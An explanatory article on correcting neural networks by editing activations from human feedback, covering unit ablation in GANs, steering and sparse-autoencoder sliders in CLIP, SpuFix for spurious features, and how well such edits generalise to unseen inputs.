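# Editing neuron activations from human feedback so that corrections generalise to unseen inputs

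## What does it mean to correct a model by editing its activations?

Activation editing is a way to correct a trained neural network by changing the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The more common method is to collect examples of a mistake, label them with the right answers and train the network further. With activation editing, a person who sees an image classifier label an apple as a music player, or an image generator put a watermark across a landscape, looks for the internal parts behind the mistake and changes their outputs. The hope is that one such correction will also prevent similar mistakes on inputs nobody has looked at.

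Editing a model is meant to avoid the practical drawbacks of other ways to correct it. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) described the two workarounds that practitioners used at the time. Retraining from scratch with the corrected cases added takes a lot of computation. A lookup table that overrides the model on known failures takes almost none, but it fails when the input changes slightly. For example, a photograph of the same object from another angle still gets the old wrong answer.

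### Units, activations, weights and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. In an image network, a unit is usually one channel of a layer's output, and its activation is a map with one number for each position in the picture. Training sets the weights, which are the network's stored parameters. They then stay fixed, while the network computes new activations for each input.

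Some units respond to things that people have words for. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, although the training labels named only scenes. To measure how much the network relied on these units, the researchers set their outputs to zero (called ablation) without retraining the network or changing anything else. Ablating these four of the layer's 512 units cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Ablating the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The experiment damaged a skill rather than repairing a fault, but it showed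 that a small edit can have a large and fairly narrow effect.

Not every concept has its own unit. CLIP, OpenAI's model for scoring how well an image matches a piece of text, has a unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco unit, even though CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken there. They suspected that the information lay in a direction (a weighted combination of many units in a layer) or in some more complicated structure.

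*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarises a common method for computing a direction. The method averages a layer's list of activations, h, over examples that have some property, then subtracts the average over examples that lack it. The result is the direction d. Replacing h with h + αd while the network runs pushes the output towards the property when α is positive and away from it when α is negative. Researchers call this steering. They can also edit the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active components.

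### How this differs from other corrections

An activation edit changes the outputs of a model's units while it runs, without changing its weights. A weight edit changes the stored parameters, often to values calculated to produce the desired activations.

Fine-tuning also changes weights, but the person supplies only inputs and correct outputs, and an optimisation procedure determines which weights to change and by how much. In training on human preferences, people instead pick the better of two outputs. A second model typically learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. This suits tasks with no single right answer. In both methods, human judgement reaches the network only through its outputs, and nobody has to say why an output was wrong. Activation editing, by contrast, requires a claim that particular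 units or a particular direction caused the mistake, and the correction depends on that claim, which may be false.

Steering and fine-tuning can use the same data. In one comparison in *Steer2Edit* (2026), which converts steering into weight edits, ordinary fine-tuning used examples from the same set that supplied the steering vectors.

Edits also differ in how long they last. A one-off edit applies to a single input and leaves the model unchanged for the next, while a permanent edit applies to every later input. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports both kinds, using a classifier that scores human-named concepts and then predicts a label from those scores. The classifier had labelled a picture of a strainer "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. Changing the activation of the concept "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 for that picture gave the right label. The permanent edits instead changed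 weights in the final layer. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images but made 17 correct ones wrong, raising overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

Activation edits, like weight edits, can be permanent. One method that Sinitsin and colleagues tested computes a vector from the mistaken example and adds it to a layer's activations for all subsequent inputs. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes that a steering vector takes little compute and is reversible, but acts all the time, even when it isn't relevant. An edit can be both permanent and conditional if the vector is written into the outgoing weights of a particular unit. The vector then acts in proportion to that unit's activation, so it has no effect when the unit is inactive.

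### An apple with a label on it

CLIP's well-known vulnerability to typographic attacks, in which written words in a picture override the object in it, makes a good worked example. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported the fault in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In one of their pictures, which The Decoder reproduced, CLIP labels an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The fault persists in later models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26% on average when such text was present.

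Suppose a very small classifier has two units. Unit s responds to fruit shapes and unit t to written text. The classifier computes two scores and picks the label with the higher one:

apple score = 2s

iPod score = 0.5s + 1.5t

A labelled apple produces s = 0.8 and t = 1. Its apple score is 1.6 and its iPod score is 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, so the classifier answers "iPod". Setting t to zero leaves the apple score at 1.6 and drops the iPod score to 0.4, which corrects the answer. The table shows how the same edit affects two more pictures, and what one small step of fine-tuning does instead.

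| Picture | s | t | Original scores (apple / iPod) | With t set to zero | After one fine-tuning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled apple | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 / 1.9 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 1.76 / 1.74 |
| Apple with a bolder label | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 / 2.25 | 1.8 / 0.45 | 1.99 / 2.06 |
| Real iPod | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 1.4 |

Zeroing t corrects the prediction for the bolder label as well, but it also removes the only evidence for the real iPod, which the classifier recognised by its lettering alone. The edit would not have caused this error if it had been applied only to the first apple. Making it permanent is equivalent to changing the weight 1.5 to zero, since t feeds nothing else here.

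The fine-tuning step uses only the first apple and its correct label. Standard training raises the weights of the correct class, and lowers those of the wrong one, in proportion to the activations. With a step size of 0.1, the apple score becomes 2.08s + 0.1t and the iPod score becomes 0.42s + 1.4t. The first apple is now barely classified correctly and the bolder one is still wrong, though more steps would fix it. The apple score also gains an odd new term, 0.1t, which makes text count as evidence for apples. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, saw the same thing in CLIP. Fine-tuning on a single corrected picture could correct the predictions for many of the labelled objects, but it also tied the word "iPod" to the class in that picture, lowered accuracy on ordinary iPods, or did both.

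A gentler edit would reduce the weight from 1.5 to a smaller positive value, w. The model gets the first apple right when w is below 1.2, but gets the one with the bolder label right only when w is below 1.125. At w = 1.15, the edit corrects the picture that prompted it but fails on the one with the bolder label. At w = 1.1, it works on all three pictures but would fail on a label bold enough to give t = 2.

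Setting t to zero only when s is above 0.5 looks more promising. This corrects both apples and leaves the iPod unchanged. But a photograph of a real iPod next to an apple might also give s = 0.8 and t = 1, the same activations as the labelled apple, and no rule based only on these two units could separate them.

### Reliability, generality and locality

A correction can be said to have "worked" in three different senses. A single output may now be right. The model may have changed for all inputs, though this doesn't show that the change helps. Or the model may have stopped making the same kind of error on new inputs, which is usually what the person correcting it wants.

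Researchers want an edit to fix the case that prompted it (reliability), fix similar errors on inputs not used to make it (generality), and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged (locality). Permanently zeroing t is reliable but not local. It also shows some generality, though the evidence for this is one extra apple. Sinitsin and colleagues asked for reliability, locality and speed, but did not list generality, which later work treats as a separate requirement.

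An edit's generality depends on which inputs count as similar to the one corrected. For language models, *One for All* (2025) tests generality with rephrased versions of the edited question. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, count two images as neighbours if they are semantically alike, such as when they belong to the same category. For the labelled apple, "similar" could mean other apples with the same note, any object with that note, or any object with any misleading word on it. An edit that works on other apples with the same note can still fail on other objects with different misleading words.

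Reliability alone is weak evidence, because whoever makes the edit can keep adjusting it until the example comes out right. In the toy classifier, zeroing t, lowering w to 1.15 and taking the fine-tuning step all correct the first apple. Zeroing t is the only edit that also corrects the bolder one, but it is also the only one that misclassifies the iPod. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 1,000 factual corrections to language models. Fine-tuning almost any part of any layer corrected nearly all the facts, but the choice of where to edit affected generality and how much of the model's other ability survived.

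The trade-off in the toy example also appears in CLIP. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) permanently silenced the attention heads that carry written text into CLIP's summary of an image. (An attention head is a group of units that gathers information from different parts of the input.) An automatic procedure chose the heads, 29 of 288 in one version of CLIP, without a person diagnosing individual errors. Accuracy on photographs of objects with handwritten notes, none of which were used to choose the heads, rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. Accuracy on a standard set of ordinary images fell only from 79.8% to 79.5%, but accuracy on a test of reading printed words fell from about 66% to 35.5%. A locality check that used only the ordinary images would have missed the drop in reading accuracy.

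Making an edit conditional helps somewhat. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared suppressing text-reading heads on every image with suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large relative to its output on text-free images. Averaged over five versions of CLIP, the unconditional edit raised accuracy on one set of labelled objects from 45.6% to 82.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point. The conditional edit reached 76.8% on the labelled objects, with almost no loss on ordinary images. However, its trigger detects strong text without distinguishing misleading text from useful text, so a real iPod with clear lettering might still activate it.

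Changing the input image sometimes works better than editing the network's activations. Hufe and colleagues also used a separate detector to find text in the image and blur it, which beat their own edit on synthetic labelled images in all five model sizes. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes an activation edit that masks the text by altering roughly 0.02% of CLIP's neurons. This cut the success rate of typographic attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as low as the 7.6% achieved by masking the pixels. Blurring requires searching every image for text, whereas heads only need to be silenced once.

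Using one noticed mistake to reduce future ones takes five steps. First, someone judges an output to be wrong. Second, a person or a procedure locates the units or the direction responsible. Third, an edit changes them so that the model gets that case right. Fourth, the edit has to become permanent. This is a separate problem, because *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning can overwrite an edit. Fifth, someone tests the edit on held-out inputs that nobody used to make or choose it.

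## How does a person's judgement become a choice of units to edit?

A person who notices that CLIP has labelled an apple "iPod" knows the output is wrong, but not which of the network's thousands of units to change. To find those units, researchers ask people for different kinds of feedback. Sometimes people identify a unit directly, but otherwise their feedback only narrows the search, and software ranks the candidates.

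### Forms of feedback

The most direct method is to show a person the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the unit looks faulty. In GAN Dissection, an early study of image generators, labelling units this way took about ten minutes. The answers identify which units to edit. But the person sees only the images that activate a unit most, and the unit may have behaved differently in the picture that went wrong.

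People can also misread what the images have in common. Vision transformers split an image into patches and mix information between them. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that, because of this mixing, the patch where a component is most active often appears alongside the component's trigger without being the trigger. One component in CLIP seemed to detect open mouths, but eyes and a nose also had to be present for it to activate.

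The images that activate a component most can also show that a guess about its meaning is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) looked for a "Brazil" component in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. One component responded to the paper's pictures of Brazil, but the images in a large standard collection that activated it most showed lamps.

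A person can instead judge whether a component is relevant to the task. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six computer science students to do this for concept bottleneck models, the concept-scoring classifiers described earlier. The models sorted waterbirds from landbirds or dogs from cats, and the students flagged concepts that seemed irrelevant, such as a beach behind the bird. For one type of model, the students saw each concept as ten image patches, and two students reviewing the same model agreed 97.9% of the time on birds and 82.4% on pets. For the other type, they saw only the concept's name, and agreement was 51.4% on birds and 44.8% on pets.

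A sound judgement of relevance doesn't guarantee a good edit. Enouen and Galhotra measured accuracy on the subgroup that each model handled worst. Removing the flagged concepts raised this accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% for the bird model with image patches, but lowered it from 25.8% to 13.9% for the one with named concepts. The second model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and the researchers suspect it had learned little besides the background. The students also had to keep or remove each concept for the whole task, so they couldn't mark one as misleading for landbirds but useful for waterbirds. SHIFT, a method for language models, asks people for the same kind of judgement about sparse autoencoder components.

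Correcting a concept's value is more specific. If a model misses a lesion in a scan, a radiologist can mark the lesion as present, and the diagnosis may change from benign to malignant. The correction specifies which activation to change and what its value should be, as in the earlier case of the strainer and the concept "a hat". Enouen and Galhotra note that the same flaw comes back on new images, because the correction doesn't explain why the model got the concept wrong.

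Marking part of an image identifies a location, but not which features the model detected there. Stevens and colleagues built a tool in which a user highlights patches of an image. The software lists the components active in each patch, adds up their activations and shows example images for the strongest ones. When a user marked the wing of a blue jay, the top component appeared to stand for blue feathers. Suppressing it changed CLIP's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another image, suppressing a "sand" component in every patch made a DINOv2-based model relabel the sand as earth or water, with little change elsewhere. Both are single illustrations, so they don't show how often the method works. Another limitation is that the tool ranks components by activation, and a very active component may have little effect on the model's prediction.

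Unlike the other forms of feedback, an explanation in words can directly give the reason for a correction, but it doesn't identify any units to edit. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by storing the explanation itself and retrieving it for later inputs.

### Splitting an activation into components

Single units are often hard to judge because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. This is the main reason for using a sparse autoencoder. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the autoencoder's first half computes a longer list of component activations:

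a = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

W, b and c are numbers learned in training, and the maximum turns negative values into zeros. The second half rebuilds x from the components:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vⱼ is a direction in the layer, aⱼ is how strongly that direction is present, and ε is the reconstruction error. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large activations, so most aⱼ are zero for any one input. For one layer of CLIP, Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 components, 32 times the number of units in the layer.

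The editing tool used in Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gives each component a slider, m, that runs from −1 to 1:

a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting the slider m to −1 removes the component, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles it. If the editor keeps ε, as Stevens and colleagues do, the new activations are x + m·aⱼ·vⱼ. The slider is therefore a form of steering whose strength depends on how active the component already is, so it can't switch on a component that is at zero.

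With thousands of components, a person needs to know which sliders to try. Labarta and colleagues rank them with this score:

R = a · ∂y/∂a

Here y is the model's score for one label, and ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y changes with the component's activation a. The product estimates how much y would fall if the component were removed. It is high only if the component is both active and influential.

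Suppose a photo of a labelled apple activates four components in a model that is choosing between the answers "iPod" and "apple". The iPod score rises by 0.8 for each unit of activation in "close-up photo", 0.9 for "handwriting", 1.2 for "electronics" and 0.1 for "fruit". The apple score rises by 0.8 for "close-up photo" and 0.8 for "fruit", and does not depend on the other two. The total scores are 4.7 for iPod and 4.4 for apple, so the model answers "iPod".

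| Component | a | ∂y/∂a for iPod | R for iPod | iPod / apple with m = −1 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up photo | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 / 2.4 | iPod |
| Handwriting | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 / 4.4 | apple |
| Electronics | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.1 / 4.4 | apple |
| Fruit | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.4 / 2.0 | iPod |

Partly suppressing the handwriting component is enough to correct the answer. With m = −0.5, its activation falls from 2 to 1 and the iPod score falls to 3.8.

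### Why a high score doesn't prove the cause

The top-ranked component in the table, "close-up photo", supports both labels equally, so it is not responsible for the error. Removing it lowers both scores and leaves the answer unchanged. Ranking components by their effect on the gap between the two labels' scores would fix this particular problem, because "close-up photo" would then score 0 and "handwriting" 1.8.

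The score R can also mislead because it extrapolates from a tiny change. R is exactly right in the table, where each label's score is a simple sum, but real networks are nonlinear. For example, if y stays flat until a component's activation reaches 1.9 and then rises by 5 for each unit of activation, R at an activation of 2 is 2 × 5 = 10, but removing the component lowers y by only 0.5.

Even so, gradient-based scores seem to do much better than the common alternative of picking components whose activations rise and fall with the behaviour of interest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared the two approaches in four language models. When removing a component changed the output, an estimate equivalent to R predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A straight-line fit between activation and output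 predicted it correctly in only 17–35%, partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong.

In one of their examples, a model had to complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the component that a statistical method ranked first barely affected the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient estimate predicted both results. It became unreliable for very large edits, and was usually off by more than half when the researchers pushed components to five times their highest observed activation.

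Guo and colleagues also prove that, in general, activations and outputs observed on ordinary inputs can't determine an edit's effect. An edit may push a network into a state that none of those inputs produced, where two networks that behave identically on all those inputs could respond differently.

Other studies also find that what a component responds to can differ from what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates components that track a concept in the input from components that push the output towards it. The input-tracking components were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the components with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach. Both studies used language models, but *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron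 Interventions* (2026) describes a similar result for images. It identifies 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, but restoring only those neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of noisy images.

Labels add another source of error. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures of how interpretable a vision autoencoder's components are. The measures disagreed with one another and with a score that the researchers had checked in a user study. A component labelled "handwriting" may respond to something else, and a good result on one of these measures is only weak evidence that the label is right.

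Making an edit and checking the output shows whether a component affects the answer, but it may not single out a cause. In the table, removing either "handwriting" or "electronics" corrects the answer to apple. Doubling "fruit" also corrects it, giving iPod 5.0 and apple 6.8. A second picture can distinguish the two removals. If a bolder label raises "handwriting" to 2.4, removing "electronics" leaves iPod ahead by 4.46 to 4.4, while removing "handwriting" still corrects the answer.

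### Eight practitioners and two faults

Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never tried steering, to study how people use these tools. In sessions of about 40 minutes, the participants thought aloud while investigating two faults in CLIP, each illustrated by two pictures. One was the typographic attack, and the other was a gender bias in which replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

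For each fault, participants first saw only the ranked components, each with a text label and example images. They then got the sliders and could rerun the model after every change. Seven of the eight recognised the typographic attack, and six identified the component responsible. All eight recognised the gender bias, and seven identified the component responsible. All eight corrected both faults, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the typographic attack and 1.5 for the gender bias.

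Some participants therefore fixed errors they hadn't diagnosed. P7 corrected the typographic attack on the fourth attempt by moving sliders and watching the prediction, without recognising the problem or finding its cause. P2 saw that text was the problem but didn't identify the component responsible, and got the right answers by amplifying components for bananas and cities. Like doubling "fruit" in the table, this strengthens the right answer but leaves the misleading text in place.

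Seven of the eight participants mainly suppressed suspicious components, and only two tried amplifying helpful ones. The researchers think the interface may have encouraged this, since it put the components that contributed most to the wrong prediction at the top.

Six participants said their trust came from seeing the model respond to their edits. One called a successful suppression "a proof for the hypothesis", which is too strong because many different edits can correct the same picture. But five of the eight participants mentioned limits to their causal claims without being asked. Only one participant understood that the slider scaled an activation. Four thought they were adjusting weights and one thought they were fine-tuning the model, so some may have believed their corrections were permanent.

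Three participants warned that correcting individual predictions might not generalise. The only one with previous steering experience said an edit should work across different datasets, and another wanted results on a full test set. Three participants, one of whom had also raised the first concern, worried that changing one component would disturb others. One of them suggested showing a global score next to each local fix so users could weigh the two.

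The study didn't test whether those warnings were justified, because nobody applied the participants' edits to held-out images. The perfect success rate is also weak evidence about harder cases, because both faults were visible in the pictures themselves. One participant asked for a problem that they couldn't have worked out without the tool. Everyone did the typographic task first, so practice may explain why the second task took fewer attempts. Everyone also saw the rankings before getting the sliders, so the study can't separate the effect of steering from that of growing familiarity with the task.

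### Bible verses and decimal numbers

In an earlier case, a correction was tried on more than the example that prompted it. In 2024 the research lab Transluce released Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons in a language model are active and describes them in words. Another AI model writes the descriptions. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt rated them as good as human-written ones or slightly better.

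Transluce used Monitor to investigate why a Llama model said that 9.8 is less than 9.11. Neurons linked to Bible verses were active, which suggested that the error came from verse numbering, where 9:8 comes before 9:11. Removing those neurons corrected the answer and raised accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points.

A person's suspicion about one wrong answer had led to an edit that helped with others. How strongly this shows a general improvement depends on which numbers were compared. Ordering numbers like chapter and verse puts 9.11 above 9.8, which is wrong for decimals, but it also puts 9.31 above 9.2, which is right. If a test consisted mostly of pairs like the first, any edit that weakened verse order would score well, and the test could miss new errors on pairs like the second.

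A different explanation also led to a working repair. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied the same mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it depended on the prompt's format. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format and right every time in a simpler one. Copying the output of the layer 10 attention heads from the simpler format into the question-and-answer format corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, without changing any Bible-verse neurons. However, Sandoval had switched off random sampling, so the trials were close to repeats of a single test.

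Sandoval first suspected a different pattern in the same layer. Formatting tokens, which mark the prompt's layout, accounted for 75.6% of the layer's attention output when the model failed and 59.4% when it succeeded. But varying their share between 40% and 60% did not affect the error.

The layer-10 repair did not carry over well. The model already got three of five number pairs right in both formats, which left only two errors to correct. The repair fixed the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 but not that of 10.9 with 10.11.

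## Does switching off faulty units fix outputs nobody has inspected?

The simplest permanent edit is to ablate a unit, or switch it off, for every input, including those whose outputs nobody has inspected. How well this works on those outputs depends on what else the unit does and whether other units can produce the same fault. Much of the early evidence comes from image-generating models called generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture. It trains against a second network, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.

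### Twenty units in ten minutes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for the units that cause visual faults, or artifacts, in generated scenes. They generated 1,000 images and, for each of the 512 units in one layer, displayed the ten images that activated it most. In about ten minutes, a person flagged 20 units whose images had noticeable artifacts.

Let U stand for the flagged units, r for the activation maps at that layer, and f for all the layers that follow. The original image x and the edited image x′ are then:

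x = f(r for U, r for the other units)

x′ = f(0, r for the other units)

To measure the result, the researchers used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception first turns each image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the means (μ) and covariance matrices (Σ) of these lists in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

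Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If Inception gave only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. For example, if the real images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images had a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, FID would be (5 − 8)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. A lower FID is better, but it describes whole sets of images, so a good value doesn't guarantee that any particular image is free of faults.

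Ablating the 20 flagged units cut FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Online workers who compared edited images with the originals found the edited version more realistic 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% (about chance) for random ablation.

The person had chosen the units from a sample of 1,000 images, and the FID test used 10,000 generated images, so at least 9,000 of those were new. But the researchers picked test images that strongly activated the flagged units, where artifacts were likely and the edit had the most to change, so the images were not typical outputs. The fall in FID is good evidence that the edit carries over to uninspected images with the same kinds of fault, but it doesn't show how much the generator's average output improved.

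The exact size of the effect is also uncertain. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, reports a fall in FID from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0%. That fall in FID is 39%, similar to the 37% in the original paper.

### Replacing the person with a score

Ten minutes of labelling covers one layer of one generator, so researchers have looked for ways to flag faulty units automatically. Bau and colleagues calculated an FID for each unit. They generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated the unit most, and compared those with 50,000 real images. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that the labeller had flagged.

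A unit can have a bad FID score without being faulty. Images that activate the same unit often share a subject, so as a group they can differ from the full range of real photographs even if each one looks fine. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that the unit with the fifth-worst FID in a generator of church pictures responded to scenes that looked natural.

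Their own method starts from human judgements of whole images:

1. The researchers labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or faulty.
2. They trained a classifier on the labels, then used a heat-map method to mark the region of each faulty image that most influenced the classifier's verdict.
3. For each unit, they divided the overlap between its most active area and the marked region by the total area that the two covered. The average over faulty images is the unit's defective score, D.
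4. In each of the first six layers, they took the 20% of units with the highest scores and replaced each activation h with 0.9(1 − D)h, after rescaling D to lie between 0 and 1.

A unit with D = 0.6 therefore keeps 36% of its activation, and one with D = 1 keeps none. Tousi and colleagues call this sequential correction. They introduced it because zeroing 20 units in a single layer failed to fix some faults, such as texture errors. Zeroing 15 hand-picked units fixed a texture error that remained after zeroing the automatically chosen ones. Zeroing many more units in one layer shrank a stain in one picture's sky but also degraded the trees and the church.

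The table gives FID for 1,000 faulty images from each of three generators, with normal images for comparison. The values aren't comparable with those from *GAN Dissection*, because FID depends on the number of images in each set.

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Faulty, random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Faulty, units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
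| Faulty, units with the highest D ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Faulty, sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, unedited | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Choosing units by FID made the face images worse than no correction. Sequential correction did best in all three cases, though the gain for faces was small. People then examined 500 corrected images from each generator and judged 47–55% of them normal and 86–96% improved, depending on the generator.

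These results come from images that people had already labelled as faulty, so they don't measure how the edit would affect a fresh batch of images. The paper shows examples of normal images that the edit barely changed, but also portraits in which the background was the problem and the correction removed the person's glasses too. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to associate some irrelevant features with faults.

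The method was harder to apply to StyleGAN2, a newer generator whose filters vary from image to image. Tousi and colleagues couldn't easily make one list of faulty units for all images, so they chose units separately for each image. FID on 100 faulty faces fell only from 117.91 to 113.08.

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) used no labels in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*. They noticed that units in faulty regions were often active only for a narrow range of the generator's random inputs. To measure this, they took a unit's activation at one position in the picture and varied one input number in both directions until the activation reached zero or the number reached a set limit. They then fitted a parabola through the two end points and the starting point. A sharp curve means the unit is active only near the original input. They averaged the curvature over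 all the input numbers to get the "local activation" score.

The researchers used this score to choose which units to suppress. They also used it to choose the test images, taking the 1,000 with the highest scores out of 10,000. After correction, an automatic measure of realism rose in five of seven generators. It fell in the other two, from 1.017 to 1.002 for bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. Tousi and colleagues had improved the same two types of generator using human labels, but they measured quality differently.

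### A lamp and its reflection

A unit that clearly controls an effect may not control all of it. Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, searched a StyleGAN2 bedroom generator for a unit that controls lamps. A person chose one generated bedroom and marked the patch of wall where a lamp's light fell. The researchers then zeroed each of 5,120 units (numbers that each control one channel) in turn and ranked them by how much the marked patch changed. They kept only the top unit, although the top five affected different aspects of the lighting, including reflections, lampshade size, colour and the angle of the light.

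Raising this unit's value brightened the lamps realistically in newly generated bedrooms. Pushing it below zero to switch the lamps off often left unnatural dark patches over them. Dimming a lamp with one unit could also leave the lamp's reflected light on the wall. In talks, Bau, a co-author of the paper, has described about 20 units that controlled subtler lighting effects. Checking only the lamp after editing the main unit could therefore miss errors elsewhere in the room.

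The unit also changed every lamp in the picture. To adjust just one, Cui and colleagues applied the new value only to the part of the activation map around that lamp.

They then used the edited generator to make training data for a second network that could relight real photographs. Each training pair showed the same bedroom with different values of the lamp unit. To teach the network to switch lamps off, the researchers used the brightened picture as the input and the original as the target, which avoided the dark patches. The network also worked on some pictures unlike any bedroom, but in one it turned off a flashlight and left the reflected light on the table. The numerical comparison with real photographs used 206 pairs and covered only switching lights on.

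### Subtracting a feature from a class score

Researchers have used the same idea to remove spurious features from classifiers. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, may label a bird feeder "hummingbird" even with no bird in the picture. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder, and a similar share show part of one.

The feeder may not have a unit of its own, so Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, worked with directions rather than single units. They multiplied each activation in the classifier's last hidden layer by the weight connecting it to a class, which gives that unit's contribution to the class score. They then applied principal component analysis to these contributions across the class's training images to find the directions along which they vary most. This splits the class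 score f into one contribution per direction (α₁, α₂ and so on), plus a constant.

For each class, a person looked at ten components, each shown with the five training images where it contributed most, heat maps, and an artificial image designed to maximise its contribution. The person marked a component as spurious if the pictures consistently showed something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained across 233 classes.

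The correction, called SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of these components:

f′ = f − Σ max(αⱼ, 0), summed over the class's spurious components

Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder gets a bee score of 7 and a hummingbird score of 9, of which 4 comes from the feeder. SpuFix lowers the hummingbird score to 5, so the classifier answers "bee". For a clear picture of a hummingbird at a feeder, the hummingbird score might drop from 14 to 10, which is still high enough for the classifier to answer "hummingbird". But if the bird is barely visible, removing the feeder's contribution may lead to a wrong answer.

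Neuhaus and colleagues tested SpuFix on 7,500 photographs, each showing one of 100 spurious features without the class object. They measured how often the classifier gives a real example of the class a higher probability than it gives one of these photographs. With SpuFix, this rose from 0.630 to 0.763, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were on pictures in which the class object, such as an ice hockey puck, was out of view.

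As in *GAN Dissection*, the test favoured inputs where the edit had a lot to suppress. The researchers found candidate photographs by ranking a large collection according to the same components that SpuFix suppresses, and two people then checked them. The researchers report that, in a separate check, the improvement didn't depend on this way of collecting images.

The same labels can also be used to correct other classifiers. For each spurious component, the researchers find the direction in the new classifier whose strength best tracks that of the original component across the class's training images, then subtract its positive contribution in the same way. The gains were smaller than for the original classifier. The measure rose from 0.748 to 0.795 for ResNet101 and from 0.912 to 0.914 for a large CLIP model. Accuracy usually changed by 0.1 percentage points or less, though two classifiers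 lost 0.4 points.

More training data sometimes helped more than editing with SpuFix. SpuFix raised the score of one vision transformer from 0.850 to 0.859, but a version pretrained on a much larger set of labelled images scored 0.917 without it.

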